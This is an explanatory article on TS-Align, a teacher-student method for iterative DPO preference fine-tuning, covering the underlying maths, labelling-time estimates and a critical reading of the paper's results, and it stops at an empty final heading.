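# TS-Align: iterative preference fine-tuning with a teacher and a student reward model

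## What problem does TS-Align address?

TS-Align is a method for fine-tuning a large language model over several rounds on comparisons between its own answers, without new human labels. Two other models compare the answers, a large, slow "teacher" and a small, fast "student", and "TS" stands for "teacher-student". Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *TS-Align*. The seven authors worked at the National University of Singapore, Tencent AI Lab, Peking University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. They released a preprint in May 2024 and published the paper that November in the Findings of EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing.

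TS-Align addresses the practical difficulty of getting fresh comparisons for preference training. Training tends to work better when the comparisons are fresh, but they require money or computing time in every round.

### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, but that isn't enough to make it answer questions well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name but then continues with governors, executive orders and unrelated calendar facts. Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers so that those answers become more probable. SFT gives the model examples to imitate but doesn't show it which of two plausible answers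 people would prefer.

Preference fine-tuning supplies that information. It trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

A reward model (RM) turns preference pairs into a scoring rule. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to predict how well people would like the answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

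$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y^+$. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 7 and 6, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training an RM means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made.

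In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model by trial and error to earn high scores from the RM, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The language model in training goes by the name of policy model. Rafailov and colleagues considered this procedure complex and often unstable, and they found a way round it, direct preference optimization (DPO). They started from a known result: for any reward function $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift is

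$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,g(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $g(y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)$ minus the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substitute the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula and the separate RM disappears. What remains is a loss on the policy model itself, which for one pair is

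$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(y^+)-\beta\,g_\theta(y^-)\big),\qquad g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy model assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference. The difference $g_\theta(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began.

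Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −45, so it favours the worse answer. Before training, $g_\theta$ is zero for both answers, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. After some training, the policy model gives both answers −48. The preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3. With $\beta=0.1$, the bracket is $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. Changes of the same size in the wrong direction would have raised it to 0.97. The gradient also gives more weight to pairs that the model has in the wrong order. The weight is proportional to 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

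DPO does away with reinforcement learning and with the RM as a training target. It still needs someone, or something, to mark the pairs.

### From a fixed dataset to repeated rounds

In its original form, DPO trains on offline data, a preference dataset collected beforehand and fixed throughout training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes this to the cost and delay of human feedback, and identifies the drawback as distribution shift, meaning that the pairs may look little like what the model now writes. For example, a dataset might contain thousands of comparisons between curt answers when the model's fault is that it rambles.

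On-policy data avoids the mismatch because both answers in each pair come from the current policy model. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports experiments in which the kind of data that helps DPO changes with the stage of training, so some developers begin with an offline phase. Still, as a model goes through repeated updates, its answers will eventually stop matching those in any fixed dataset.

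Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed iterative DPO as a way to keep the data current. In its general form the loop runs as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy model.
2. Score every answer with an RM.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, mark the first as preferred, and discard the rest.
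4. Train the policy model on these pairs with DPO.
5. Return to the first step with the updated model and, usually, new prompts.

Xu and colleagues started with a round of DPO on human preferences for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, then ran the loop once, sampling four answers per prompt from the model. The extra round raised the model's score on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, from 50.2% to 53.6%.

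Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers makes sense because RMs are poor at judging between answers of similar quality. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's helpfulness RM agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where one answer was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible or uncertain. An RM is therefore more likely to have ranked a pair correctly when the gap in scores is wide. However, the top-scoring answer out of many is also the most likely to have come top because the RM overrated it.

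Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared offline and iterative DPO on the same initial preference data. Iterative DPO performed better with models of both 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They attributed part of the gap to the separate reward model, which judged newly generated answers more accurately than the implicit preferences of a DPO-trained policy model did. If they are right, the choice of labeller matters a good deal, independently of how fresh the data is.

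### Who should label the pairs?

People are the obvious labellers. Meta used them for Llama 2, the example Zhang and colleagues had in mind in 2024. It trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF and collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches. Meta kept collecting them because each improved version writes differently from the last, and an RM that hasn't been trained on the new kind of answer can quickly lose accuracy. For Llama 3, Meta went through six rounds and gathered new annotations in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Few other developers could afford new annotations for every update.

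A second option is to let the policy model judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt, grade each out of five, and train with DPO on the best and worst. The model's answers improved, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds of DPO. However, they started with a 70-billion-parameter model and some human-labelled seed data, and tested only one setting. The model's judging also depended heavily on the grading prompt. Before DPO, one prompt produced 65.1% agreement with human rankings and another only 26.6%. The average answer also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledged may have inflated the results.

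Zhang and colleagues objected that self-judging depends on the quality of the base model, may fail on smaller models, and tends to favour the model's own style. Their own policy model had 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the earlier self-judging model. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that a single self-rewarding update can fail when the initial model is weak, but that the initial model's influence fades exponentially over further rounds. This only partly answers the objection, because the reward in their analysis is the log probability that the model gives to an answer. The theorem describes a model growing more confident and consistent, and does not guarantee that people would share the model's preferences.

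That leaves an external RM. A large RM judges more reliably, but iterative DPO requires it to score every sampled answer to every prompt in every round. Zhang and colleagues considered this too costly and slow for large amounts of data. The same problem arises with much newer models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the policy model and the cheap RM, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. It treats direct training on the expert's scores as a best-case reference that is impractical for ordinary training.

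A small RM takes little compute to run, but training against it goes wrong more easily. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the standard evidence for this in 2024. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" RM instead. They trained smaller RMs, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimized a language model against the small RMs while tracking the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but past a certain point the gold score fell while the small RM's score kept rising. They called this overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

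For the simplest method, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small RM scores highest, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from the model's original distribution. The curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and then declines. The constants $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the size of the RM, and larger RMs reached better gold scores.

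TS-Align's student has about 370 million parameters, well inside the range that Gao and colleagues tested, but their setup differed from TS-Align's. Their RMs had a different architecture and stayed fixed, and their optimization went much further. They ran the sampling method up to a KL divergence of about 10, whereas picking the best of 16 answers, as TS-Align does, corresponds to about 1.8. That figure doesn't include the further change to the policy model from DPO training. The experiment gives good reason to worry about a small RM, but it doesn't show how large the damage would be in TS-Align's setting.

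More labels would improve a small RM, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold RM and small RMs of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40% over that range.

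Zhang and colleagues therefore split the labelling between two reward models. The small one screens all the answers and picks a pair for each prompt, and the large one checks only that pair.

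## How does one round of TS-Align work, and what does it save?

A round of TS-Align involves a policy model, a student and a teacher, and it updates the first two. In the main experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the policy model starts as Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that Stanford researchers made from Llama. The teacher is UltraRM-13B, an RM with 13 billion parameters built on Llama 2, and it stays fixed throughout. Algorithm 1 in the paper writes the policy model and the student as $\pi_t$ and $S_t$, counting from zero, so $\pi_0$ and $S_0$ serve in round 1. With the paper's settings, a round runs as follows:

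1. Draw 30,000 prompts, 5,000 from each of six public datasets.
2. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from $\pi_t$, which gives 480,000 answers.
3. Score every answer with $S_t$. For each prompt, keep the answers with the highest and lowest scores and discard the other 14.
4. Score the remaining two with the teacher, and mark the one that it scores higher as preferred. This sometimes reverses the student's order.
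5. Retrain the student on these pairs and all earlier ones, which gives $S_{t+1}$.
6. Train the policy model on the new pairs with DPO, which gives $\pi_{t+1}$.

Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds, so $S_0$ selects the pairs in round 1 and $S_1$ selects them in round 2. The final update produces $S_2$, which never labels any data for the Alpaca policy they report. Given the same answers, TS-Align and student-only labelling would select the same pairs in round 1, since both use $S_0$. They would differ only where the teacher reverses the order of a pair, and the student's learning can't affect the policy until round 2.

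For the sixth step, Zhang and colleagues add a small supervised term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the negative log-probability of the preferred answer. TS-Align describes it only as a way to stabilize training, but it also counters a known weakness of DPO, which compares how much the two answers' log-probabilities have changed and ignores their final values. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −50 to −52 while the rejected answer's falls from −45 to −50. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the model has become less likely to write the better answer. The supervised term rises when this happens, so it discourages the change.

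The policy training fits on one 40-gigabyte GPU because it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Algorithm 1 starts the second round of DPO from the updated policy, but the paper describes the frozen reference model only as a copy of $\pi_0$, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose which of the two to use as the reference in that round.

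### Building and updating the student

The student is a RoBERTa-Large encoder, which turns a whole text into a set of numbers and doesn't generate text. Zhang and colleagues added a final layer that outputs one score between 0 and 1. They first trained the model to predict hidden words in prompts joined to answers. This step, called masked language modelling, adapts the encoder to the kind of text it will score.

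They then trained it on 40,000 preference pairs, drawn equally from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Stanford's SHP, PKU-BeaverTails and UltraFeedback. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) classes UltraFeedback as synthetic data in which a judge model scores the answers. About a quarter of the student's training pairs therefore carry an AI system's preferences, although the TS-Align paper calls all of them human preference data.

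The student learns from each pair through a margin ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=\max(0,\;s^--s^++0.1)$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the student's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. Once the preferred answer scores at least 0.1 higher, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the weights. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens.

A model this small can be a decent RM in at least some areas. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports that encoders with 400 million parameters compete with models over 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety. But they did worse on conversation, and four of the six prompt sources in TS-Align's first round are conversational datasets.

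Retraining the student only on the newest labels could make it forget what it learned before. Zhang and colleagues guard against this with adapters. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) describes adapters as small modules inserted into each transformer layer after the attention step and after the feed-forward step. Each adapter passes its input through a narrow bottleneck, so it has few parameters compared with the layer.

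The student gets one adapter for the original 40,000 pairs and another for each round's 30,000 teacher-labelled pairs. Each adapter trains only on its own batch, while the shared encoder trains on all of them. Zhang and colleagues then average the adapters' weights into one set, so that scoring doesn't slow down as batches accumulate. The original pairs stay in the encoder's training data, but their share falls to 57% after the first round and 40% after the second, so the teacher's influence grows.

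### A worked example

This example uses one prompt with four answers instead of 16. The scores are invented, and the two models use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Answer | Student score | Teacher score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.33 | 1.6 |

Student-only labelling trains the policy model to prefer A over D. TS-Align selects the same two answers, but the teacher scores D higher, so the policy model learns to prefer D over A. Teacher-only labelling would have trained it to prefer B over C.

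The reversed pair also corrects the student. D is now the preferred answer, so under $S_0$'s scores the loss is $0.81-0.33+0.1=0.58$. If the teacher had confirmed A over D, the sum would have been −0.38 and the loss zero. At the start of retraining, most confirmed pairs therefore have zero loss and don't change the student. The first corrections come from reversed pairs and from prompts whose answers all score within 0.1 of each other. Confirmed pairs may begin to contribute later, if retraining shifts the student's scores enough to bring those pairs back within the margin.

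The student discarded B before the teacher scored any answers, so the teacher can't recover it, even though it would rate B far above the rest. The student also gets no signal that it underrated B. The teacher can only correct the order of the two answers the student selects.

A hard label also leaves out how close the comparison was. In the example, if the Bradley-Terry formula applies, the teacher's scores imply a 60% chance that D is better than A and a 92% chance that B is better than C. TS-Align records only that D won, so the DPO loss and the student's loss both treat this narrow win the same as a decisive one.

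### How much labelling time it saves

In a teacher-only round, UltraRM would have to score all 480,000 answers. TS-Align reduces that to 60,000, two for each prompt. The student still has to score all 480,000, though, so the time saved depends on how much faster the student runs. Zhang and colleagues measured 23.19 instances a second for the student and 14.60 for the teacher. They didn't work out the time for a whole round, but their speeds allow an estimate, taking an "instance" to be one scored answer. With $K$ answers per prompt and speeds $v_S$ and $v_T$ for the student and the teacher,

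$$\frac{\text{TS-Align labelling time}}{\text{teacher-only labelling time}}=\frac{K/v_S+2/v_T}{K/v_T}=\frac{v_T}{v_S}+\frac{2}{K}$$

Based on the paper's figures, the relative labelling time is $0.63+0.125=0.755$, so labelling takes 6.9 hours a round instead of 9.1, a saving of about 25%. If an instance is a pair of answers, both times halve and the percentage stays the same.

Cutting the teacher's work eightfold thus reduces labelling time by only a quarter, because the student is just 1.6 times as fast as the teacher. Sampling more answers wouldn't help much, since the saving can't exceed 37% at these speeds, however large $K$ is. With five or fewer answers per prompt, TS-Align would be slower than using the teacher for everything.

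The small difference in speed is surprising because the teacher has about 35 times as many parameters. The student's software may have slowed it down. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) timed an encoder RM of similar size on a laptop GPU. Compiling the model cut the median time per answer from 57 to 19 milliseconds. The RM scored about 40 answers a second one at a time in their own inference engine, 10 or 11 in batches where they padded short answers to match long ones, and more than 50 when they batched answers of similar length. If similar changes made TS-Align's student three times as fast and left the teacher's speed unchanged, the saving would rise to about 67%.

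A slower teacher has the same effect. In the table, the student runs at its measured speed and each prompt has 16 answers. The teacher runs at UltraRM's measured speed in the first row and at hypothetical speeds in the others.

| Student's speed relative to teacher's | Teacher-only labelling, hours per round | TS-Align labelling, hours per round | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (UltraRM-13B) | 9.1 | 6.9 | 24.5% |
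| 5 times | 28.7 | 9.3 | 67.5% |
| 10 times | 57.5 | 12.9 | 77.5% |
| 100 times | 575 | 77.6 | 86.5% |

The saving approaches 87.5%, the share of answers that the teacher no longer scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for much slower teachers such as Llama 3.1 405B, and for closed models such as GPT-4. The case for TS-Align is much stronger with these teachers than with the one they tested. Human annotators are even slower and more expensive. At the paper's figures of $0.30 and about 37 seconds per judgement, having them check the 30,000 selected pairs would cost $9,000 and take 309 hours a round.

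These estimates leave out two kinds of work. The first is generating the answers, which the policy model does one token at a time, whereas an RM scores each answer in a single pass. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that generation takes more than 68.4% of RLHF's running time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% to over 95% for models that write long chains of reasoning. Both describe reinforcement learning, so the proportions won't carry over exactly to iterative DPO, but TS-Align also has to generate 480,000 new answers a round. If teacher-only labelling took a tenth of a round, cutting that time by a quarter would shorten the round by 2.5%.

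TS-Align also has to retrain the student, which is unnecessary when the teacher does all the labelling. After round 1, the student trains on 70,000 pairs, or 140,000 answers. By a common rule of thumb, training on a text takes about three times as much computation as scoring it, so one pass over this data takes as much as scoring 420,000 answers. At the student's measured scoring speed, that would take five hours, more than twice the 2.2 hours saved on labelling. Training could take much less time if it used the GPU more efficiently than scoring does. Even so, it is doubtful that TS-Align saved much time overall with UltraRM as the teacher.

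### Which comparisons are worth the expense?

TS-Align sends the teacher one pair for every prompt, regardless of the student's confidence. It picks the pair with the widest gap in student scores, which is the pair the student is least likely to have ranked wrongly. The later paper *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does roughly the opposite, using a more compute-intensive judge only when the reward model is uncertain.

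Their small model is an 8-billion-parameter reward model (RM) that compares two answers directly. It gives a prediction and an uncertainty value, which rises as a pair looks less like the RM's training data. If the uncertainty is above a set threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model; otherwise, the method keeps the RM's prediction. The method deliberately ignores uncertainty that comes from people disagreeing about which answer is better, because a stronger judge can't do much about that.

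Xu and colleagues tested the rule on the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. As a control, they sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

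Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to the judge worked as well as sending a random 42.5%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% achieved 86% of the possible improvement in 55% of the time it took to judge every pair. The uncertainty rule fell further short on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, where it scored 81.9% with 44.1% of pairs sent, compared with 88.1% for the judge alone and 68.0% for the RM alone.

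The benefit was smaller once they trained a policy model on the resulting labels. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the model scored 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training on labels from the RM alone. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge raised the score to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for a similar number of random pairs. Sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, which is lower than with the RM alone. Better labels shouldn't lower the score, so differences of a point or two here may be largely noise.

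Xu and colleagues keep their reward model fixed while the policy model trains. They call updating the reward model with the judge's verdicts "a natural extension" and leave it for future work. TS-Align, published a year earlier, does this, but it has no measure of uncertainty to guide which verdicts it collects.

That may be a disadvantage for the student. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label when training an RM, and TS-Align's selection rule avoids them where possible. But the same pairs also have to train the policy model, which seems to need answers that differ clearly in quality. Melikidze and colleagues tested this with a scheme much like TS-Align. For each prompt, 30 different language models write answers, a lightweight RM selects two, a large judge model labels only those two, and the RM retrains on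 the label. Selecting the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 0.120 after DPO, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and only 0.016 and 0.023 for two methods that tended to pair one strong answer with another.

Having the judge score all 30 answers and taking the best and worst gave 0.111, slightly less than the small RM's selection. This is good evidence for the main idea of TS-Align, that a small model can choose pairs for a large one to label. But the conditions were favourable, because answers from 30 models of very different ability vary far more than 16 answers from Alpaca-7B, which makes it easier for a small RM to find a good contrast.

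*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with answers from a single policy model. Its method chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest gap in the model's own implicit DPO reward. This didn't consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in general ability with one fragile 2-billion-parameter model. The result doesn't transfer directly to TS-Align, because the selector was the policy model itself and not a separately trained reward model.

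Sampling only two answers to each prompt and having the teacher label them would take much less compute. With UltraRM as the teacher, each round would need 1.1 hours of labelling, an eighth of TS-Align's answer generation and no student. Zhang and colleagues tried this for one round and found that larger pools of answers generally gave better results. But the teacher chose from the larger pools in that test, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement remains when the student chooses.

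## How does it compare with other ways of running iterative DPO?

Zhang and colleagues compared TS-Align with five other ways of tuning Alpaca-7B. Each tuned model answered the prompts in seven test sets, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers with those of the untuned model. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the tuned model wins, so an unchanged model would score about 50%.

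Four of the test sets come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data: Helpful Base, Helpful Online, Helpful Rejection and Harmless Base. BeaverTails tests safety, AlpacaEval contains general requests, and IFEval contains requests with checkable conditions, such as using a name at least five times. The table gives the average over all seven.

| Method | Source of the labels | Answers per prompt | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 2 |
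|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-only | UltraRM-13B | 16 | 67.55% | 72.09% |
| TS-Align | Student selects, UltraRM-13B ranks | 16 | 65.70% | 69.70% |
| Student-only | Initial student, $S_0$ | 16 | 65.05% | 66.89% |
| Online AI feedback (OAIF) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 60.68% | 62.14% |
| Direct DPO | Existing preference dataset | None sampled | 60.40% | – |
| Best-of-N fine-tuning | UltraRM-13B (but see below) | 16 | 55.13% | – |

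The teacher-only and student-only baselines are the closest comparisons. They use as many prompts, answers and rounds as TS-Align, but a single fixed reward model picks the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The other three baselines differ from TS-Align in several ways at once, so their lower scores are harder to interpret.

### Online AI feedback, offline pairs and best-of-N

In OAIF, the policy model writes two answers to each prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo picks the better one, and DPO trains on the result. Two random answers are often about equally good, so DPO learns little from many of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues give this as a key reason for OAIF's low score. GPT-3.5 could have ranked 16 answers instead, but it made only 0.55 judgements a second, about 26 times slower than UltraRM. Because the student had eight times as many answers to choose from, the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5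 is a worse labeller.

Direct DPO trains the policy model once on the 40,000 preference pairs that also trained the initial student. Student-only labelling, which uses the reward model trained on those pairs to label new answers, beat it by 4.65 points after one round. Zhang and colleagues credit the advantage to on-policy data. The different prompts and the wide quality gap between the best and worst of 16 answers may also have contributed. So may the use of a separate reward model, which Zhang, Zhou and Cai identified as part of the reason that iterative DPO beats offline DPO.

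The same pattern doesn't always hold for other models. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, one round of training with on-policy data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for offline data. But offline data helped more with a version of Zephyr-7B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, adding 12.7 points compared with 5.6 for on-policy data.

Best-of-N fine-tuning samples 16 answers to each prompt and runs supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring one. The published paper is inconsistent about which model did the scoring. In discussing the results, Zhang and colleagues treat the method as using the same labels as student-only, but they name the teacher as the scorer in their list of baselines and in the preprint's appendix. If the teacher did the scoring, the DPO result to compare it with is teacher-only's 67.55%, a lead of 12.4 points.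 If the student did, DPO's lead is 9.9 points.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps explain such a large difference. If the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

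With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10. If a kind of answer is twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, the formula makes it about 1,000 times as likely as before, relative to answers that are equally common in both groups. Real training shifts the probabilities in the same direction, but by much less. Best-of-N fine-tuning only teaches the model to imitate $\pi_w$, which here consists of Alpaca's own better answers.

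DPO doesn't always have this advantage. Pan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a fixed set of high-quality answers. Online DPO, with rejected answers from the current policy, scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone scored 35.8%. The preferred answers came from outside the policy model, so it could learn something new by imitating them.

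### How much does the teacher add?

In round 1, TS-Align differs from student-only labelling only where the teacher reverses a pair, and these reversals added 0.65 points. Letting the teacher choose from all 16 answers added 2.50 points over student-only labelling, so re-ranking the student's pairs achieved 26% of that gain.

Even that 0.65 difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.62 if we treat the test sets and the two models' results as independent. The paper's standard errors also cover only variation between test prompts. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the scores would change if the same method were run again.

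A calculation shows why re-ranking might add so little. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the student's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the teacher's. The student's highest-scoring answer would then average only 0.88 standard deviations above the mean on the teacher's scores. The teacher would reverse about one pair in twelve, raising the preferred answer's average to 0.93, still far below the 1.77 the teacher could get by choosing from all 16.

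Re-ranking helps more when the student is worse. At a correlation of 0.2, the teacher would reverse about 31% of the pairs and raise the preferred response's average score from 0.35 to 0.63. But improving the student helps much more than correcting its pairs. At a correlation of 0.8, the student's top-ranked response would average 1.41 before any re-ranking.

DPO seems to depend more on the quality of the preferred answer than on that of the rejected one. Pan and colleagues tested this with five answers to each prompt, which a 27-billion-parameter RM ranked from best to worst. When they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the preferred answer from "low" to "best", the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best answer as the preferred one and varied the rejected answer, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. Their answers came from several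 sources and probably varied more than 16 answers from Alpaca would. Still, the result fits the pattern in round 1, where re-ranking could do little to improve the preferred answer.

By round 2, TS-Align was 2.81 points ahead of student-only and 2.39 behind teacher-only, so it had closed 54% of the gap between them. The policy model started the round slightly better, the updated student $S_1$ selected another set of pairs, and the teacher re-ranked them. Any of these could have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The paper doesn't include a run in which the teacher re-ranks pairs but the student never updates, so we can't tell how much the student's learning contributes.

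Zhang and colleagues describe teacher-only as an upper bound and argue that repeated rounds let TS-Align reach it, citing a gap of "only" 2.39 points after round 2. However, the gap after round 1 was smaller, at 1.85 points. TS-Align closed a larger share of the student-to-teacher gap in round 2 because student-only fell further behind. The 0.54-point increase in TS-Align's own gap is well within the noise, so it isn't good evidence that TS-Align was falling further behind teacher-only. The growth in its lead over student-only, from 0.65 to 2.81 points, is more convincing, at about 2.5 standard errors.

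The average also hides large differences between the test sets. These are the win rates after round 2:

| Test set | Student-only | TS-Align | Teacher-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful Base | 77.57% | 79.22% | 82.92% |
| Helpful Online | 71.66% | 73.70% | 78.04% |
| Helpful Rejection | 76.52% | 79.46% | 82.68% |
| AlpacaEval | 59.63% | 62.11% | 67.65% |
| BeaverTails | 63.48% | 69.45% | 70.08% |
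| IFEval | 54.90% | 59.12% | 58.67% |
| Harmless Base | 64.47% | 64.82% | 64.57% |

The 54% estimate is too high for someone who mainly wants a more helpful assistant. On the three Helpful sets and AlpacaEval, TS-Align closed only 35% of the gap between student-only and teacher-only, and finished 3.2 to 5.5 points behind teacher-only. Just over half of its total advantage over student-only came from BeaverTails and IFEval. On BeaverTails, student-only fell by 1.5 points between rounds while TS-Align rose by 6.9.

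The choice of judge may also favour the teacher. UltraRM's training data includes UltraFeedback, whose preference scores come from GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the final answers. Methods that rely more on UltraRM may therefore score higher partly because UltraRM and the judge rate answers similarly. UltraFeedback made up only a quarter of the initial student's data.

### Human judgements and standard benchmarks

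Zhang and colleagues also paid people to compare TS-Align's answers with those of the untuned model on 200 prompts from AlpacaEval and 200 from IFEval. Three native English speakers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. Their agreement was moderate, at about 0.6.

| Comparison with untuned Alpaca-7B | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, round 1 | 61.5% | 3.5% | 35.0% |
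| AlpacaEval, round 2 | 70.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| IFEval, round 1 | 56.5% | 2.0% | 41.5% |
| IFEval, round 2 | 63.0% | 1.0% | 36.0% |

Human annotators gave the round 2 model a win rate of 71.5% on AlpacaEval and 63.5% on IFEval, with ties counted as half a win. Both are higher than the 62.1% and 59.1% from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, although each human figure has a standard error of a little over three points. This is good evidence that TS-Align improved Alpaca. It doesn't show whether TS-Align is better than student-only or nearly as good as teacher-only, because the annotators never saw answers from those models.

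The paper also uses standard benchmarks as evidence that TS-Align matches teacher-only. After two rounds, TS-Align scored 3.94 on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, and teacher-only scored 3.99. On FLASK, which rates a range of skills, they scored 2.66 and 2.68. Their scores were also close on most of the knowledge and reasoning tests. The largest difference was on IFEval, where TS-Align scored 27.6% and teacher-only 24.9%.

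The comparison doesn't include the untuned model or student-only, so it isn't clear from these similar scores whether both methods improved Alpaca equally or both left it much as it was. Some of the tests were also too hard to separate the two models. Both scored about 24% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions where guessing would give 25%. On hard mathematics problems, TS-Align scored 1.3% and teacher-only 0.8%.

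### Are the answers better or just longer?

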